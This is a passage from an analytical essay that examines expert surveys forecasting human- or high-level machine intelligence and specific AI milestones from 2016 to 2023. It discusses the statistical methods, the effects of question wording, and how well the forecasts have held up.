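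Chance could account for much of the difference between the formats. Showing that the two groups changed by different amounts would take a direct test of one change against the other, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. A low p-value in one group and a high one in the other is not enough. The low p-value, 0.0257, also narrowly misses significance under a Holm correction for testing the two formats separately, which would require it to be below 0.025.

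Extreme answers are a less likely cause, because the combined curve and the Wilcoxon test both limit their influence. The extreme figures also shrank between the surveys, which would make the forecast earlier, not later. Extreme answers do dominate the means. In 2016, the 27 answers for the 90% year had a mean of about 11,300 years but a median of 97, so one or a few people must have given enormous figures. By 2019 the mean had fallen to 625 years, so comparing only the means would make it look as if these researchers had come to expect HLMI far sooner.

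The last possibility is that the researchers who responded again were unusual. Fewer of them had studied in Asia, and 28% had taken their first degree in the United States, compared with 15% of those who did not respond again. These figures cover everyone who returned, not just the 49 whose HLMI forecasts could be matched. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave much earlier dates in 2016, so the panel's dates that year would be expected to be later than average. The panel's 2016 date was 2062, only four years later than the 2058 for all respondents that year.

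The decision to answer again could explain the further move of 14 years only if it was related to how people's views had changed, for instance if researchers who had grown more sceptical were keener to reply. Another possibility is that the missing researchers who had studied in Asia would have moved their dates earlier. Neither possibility can be ruled out, because the survey has no second forecast from the people who did not return. Of the four explanations, chance and a modest real shift towards later dates fit the evidence best, but 49 people are too few to distinguish between them.

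## Forecasts for specific tasks, and later surveys

The clearest sign of growing optimism between 2016 and 2019 is in the forecasts for milestones, the specific tasks that respondents were asked about alongside HLMI. Zhang and colleagues asked the new sample about 18 milestones from the 2016 survey and combined the answers by the median-parameters method. For 13 of the 18, the 50% year was earlier than in 2016.

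The largest shift, 29.3 years, was in the forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The forecast for writing a *New York Times* bestselling novel moved 24.7 years earlier, perhaps because of new language models such as BERT. The one for routinely choosing and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals moved 11.9 years earlier.

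| Milestone | Median-parameters, 2016 | Median-parameters, 2019 | Mean-probabilities, 2016 | Mean-probabilities, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam contest | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | 2050.3 | 2031.8 |
| Bestselling novel | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | 2049.5 | 2034.8 |
| Publishable theorems | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | 2059.8 | 2041.8 |
| Top 40 song | 2038.9 | 2031.2 | 2027.9 | 2028.0 |
| Simple Python code | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | 2024.7 | 2027.6 |
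| Phone banking | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | 2024.7 | 2026.2 |

The count of 13 depends on the method. With the mean-probabilities method, only 7 of the 18 milestones moved earlier. The three large shifts remain, at 15 to 19 years, but most of the smaller ones disappear or reverse. The forecast for Python code moves three years earlier by one method and three years later by the other.

### Whether the shift reflects changed beliefs

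The 2016 survey asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when the task would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check. A task must be feasible before anyone can achieve it, so the new wording should have led to later dates. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that if a 2019 date is earlier, "we can be certain that researcher beliefs have changed".

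That would follow if the same people had answered the same questions consistently. But the new sample consisted of different people, with an average of only 36.5 forecasts per milestone, and the team changed some of the milestone descriptions. The history essay, for example, was for a high-school class in 2016 and a college class in 2019, which may help explain why its date moved later.

The change of horizons is a bigger problem. The fixed-years format used horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 and 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Respondents may take the dates offered as a hint about when the event is likely. Comparing the answers for 10 years, the nearest horizon in 2016 and the furthest in 2019, is one way to check for this effect. The fixed-probabilities format used the same probabilities in both surveys, so it also provides a comparison.

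| Milestone | Median years to 50%, 2016 | Median years to 50%, 2019 | Median chance within 10 years, 2016 | Median chance within 10 years, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam contest | 35 | 12.5 | 5% | 50% |
| Bestselling novel | 30 | 15 | 1% | 20% |
| Top 40 song | 10 | 5.5 | 28% | 60% |
| Simple Python code | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 80% |
| History essay | 7 | 10 | 25% | 85% |

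The median chance within ten years rose for at least 16 of the 18 milestones. Some increase is natural, because ten years from 2019 ends three years later than ten years from 2016. But for laundry and the essay, the people who gave years forecast later dates in 2019 than in 2016.

For the essay, the usual difference between the formats reversed in 2019. In 2016, people who gave probabilities put a 50% chance 20 years away, while people who gave years put it 7 years away. In 2019, those who gave probabilities put it 5 years away and those who gave years put it 10 years away. Each group had only about 20 people, but the shorter horizons are the most obvious explanation.

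By the median-parameters method, the combined dates for the five milestones with the earliest 2016 dates all moved later, and those for the other 13 all moved earlier. The short horizons may also explain this pattern, if they pulled distant dates closer while dates that were already close had little room to move. Chance could contribute too, because a small group's most extreme forecasts tend to look less extreme when another group answers the same questions.

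The people who gave years are therefore a better guide. Their median wait became shorter for 11 of the 18 milestones, but only 7 of the forecast dates moved earlier, because the second survey started counting from a later year. The wait for publishable theorems fell from 50 years to 20, while the wait for phone banking rose from 6 to 8. Researchers probably became more optimistic about mathematics and novel-writing, although each of those medians comes from only 15 to 22 people. There is much less evidence that they became more optimistic about AI tasks in general.

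### Significance tests and the panel

A significance test based on the area between the 2016 and 2019 curves gave p-values below 0.05 for three milestones: grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects (0.0002), winning at Atari games (0.0012) and the Putnam (0.012). Only the first two remain significant after a Holm correction for 18 comparisons. A second test, based on the largest distance between the curves, gave a p-value below 0.05 only for the Putnam (0.010), which is not significant after the correction. The two tests gave p-values of 0.055 and 0.074 for the bestselling novel, and both gave about 0.27 for theorems.

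Zhang and colleagues also tested all the milestones together, combining the individual p-values in three ways. With the area measure, two of the combinations gave p-values of about 0.003 and the third gave 0.066. With the distance measure, all three ranged from 0.17 to 0.55. The low values show only that the answers differed, and the new horizons could have caused the difference.

By contrast, panel members who gave years forecast longer waits for milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.042). The harder wording could explain this, because someone whose views had not changed might still expect a delay between a task becoming feasible and a lab announcing it. The p-value is also probably too low, because the test treated one person's forecasts for different milestones as independent. A randomisation test on the whole panel found no significant difference.

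Individual panel members could change their forecasts a lot. Only one gave years for the Putnam, and that person moved the date for a 50% chance from 200 years away to 5 years away.

### How milestones can move while HLMI does not

In the new sample, people who expected HLMI sooner did not expect the milestones noticeably sooner. Zhang and colleagues estimated the relationship from 782 milestone forecasts by 266 people. Researchers who predicted twice as long a wait for HLMI predicted only about a 5% longer wait for a given milestone on average, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.695). The estimate is uncertain enough that the difference could be about 30%.

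The question formats may have hidden part of the relationship between people's HLMI dates and their milestone dates. People who gave probabilities had later HLMI dates, but the short horizons in their questions seem to have made some of their milestone dates earlier.

The two kinds of forecast can also diverge because HLMI in the 2016 sense requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the hardest ones. Someone who expects surgery not to be automated until 2060 can make their date for a bestselling novel 25 years earlier without changing their HLMI date. The 2019 definition allows some exceptions, but its date still depends on fairly hard tasks.

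The 2016 forecasts were also late enough to allow the largest shifts. By the median-parameters method, the Putnam date was almost 2060 and the HLMI date was 2058. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to win a mathematics contest, so the Putnam date was arguably too late to be consistent with the HLMI date. Moving the Putnam date to 2030 removed that conflict without requiring a change to the HLMI date.

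More recent evidence also suggests that short-term forecasts are little help in judging who is right about HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well.

### How the milestone forecasts have fared

Zhang and colleagues reported that AI had met two of the 2016 milestones by January 2022, while the forecasts implied about 3.9. A count of two was within the range expected by chance, which ran from one to seven. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the 2016 respondents, who forecast when tasks would be feasible rather than when someone would publicly achieve them.

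AI reached the poker and Atari milestones earlier than the 2016 respondents expected. They gave a 50% chance of AI winning at poker by mid-2021, and Pluribus did so in July 2019. Their 50% date for Atari games was late 2033, but DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020. The new sample in the 2019 survey still gave 2024 for Atari, although most of its members answered only about six months before Agent57's result.

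Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 of the 2016 survey's milestones in February 2023. He judged that 10 had been met, against about 9 expected from the median answers of people who gave years. Some of the judgements were subjective, and his 90% confidence interval ran from 7 to 15. For instance, he counted the Atari milestone as unmet, although Zhang and colleagues had counted it as met.

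Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their predicted waits had been 1.5 times longer or shorter, which suggests that they judged the overall pace well.

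The researchers were less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 milestones would be met, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore's method put them at a disadvantage, though, because it rounded their probabilities down. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted that as 10% at the time of scoring. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

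In 2023 Levermore judged the Putnam, theorem and bestseller milestones all unmet, but that judgment is now out of date for mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey still put publishable theorems 22 years away, and solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

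The theorem milestone is different because it requires a system that routinely chooses and proves publishable results by itself. Still, the new sample's date of 2044 now looks much too late, and the 2016 date of 2056 even more so. Putnam problems have known solutions and are meant for undergraduates, so AI systems will probably learn to solve them. The researchers who changed their mathematics forecasts to earlier dates in 2019 were revising them in the right direction.

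### HLMI dates after 2019

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2022 and 2023, using the 2016 definition of HLMI and the mean-probabilities method, so these results are easier to compare with the published 2016 date than the 2019 result is.

| Survey | Definition | Method | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | Mean-probabilities | 2061 |
| 2019 new sample | Human-level machine intelligence | Median-parameters | 2060 |
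| 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | Mean-probabilities | 2059, later revised to 2060 |
| 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Mean-probabilities | 2047 |

The 2022 survey received 738 responses, some of them partial. AI Impacts first reported a 50% date of 2059, but small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, and the 50% date was 2047, 13 years earlier than the revised figure. The 10% date moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

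The 2023 survey's expansion from two publication venues to six does not seem to explain the shift, because researchers from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample where Grace and colleagues checked. The question format does not explain it either. In 2023, even the people who gave probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

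Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for milestones moved much less than the date for HLMI. Of the 32 milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. In 2019, by contrast, some milestone dates moved by decades while the HLMI date hardly moved.

Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

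The large change in the forecast date for HLMI came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the previous six years, the date had moved by only a year. That small change makes it less likely that the new definition hid a large shift of opinion in 2019, because researchers would have had to change their minds back by 2022. The panel's 14-year shift towards later dates, if typical of the field, would also have had to reverse within three years. AI Impacts contacted the earlier respondents again in 2022, but its results page gives no separate HLMI date for them.

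The 2023 result also shows that answers to the HLMI question can reflect a large change in expectations, even though they are sensitive to its wording. The small change from 2016 to 2022 therefore suggests that the advances of those years, including BERT and Pluribus, did not much change when researchers expected HLMI.
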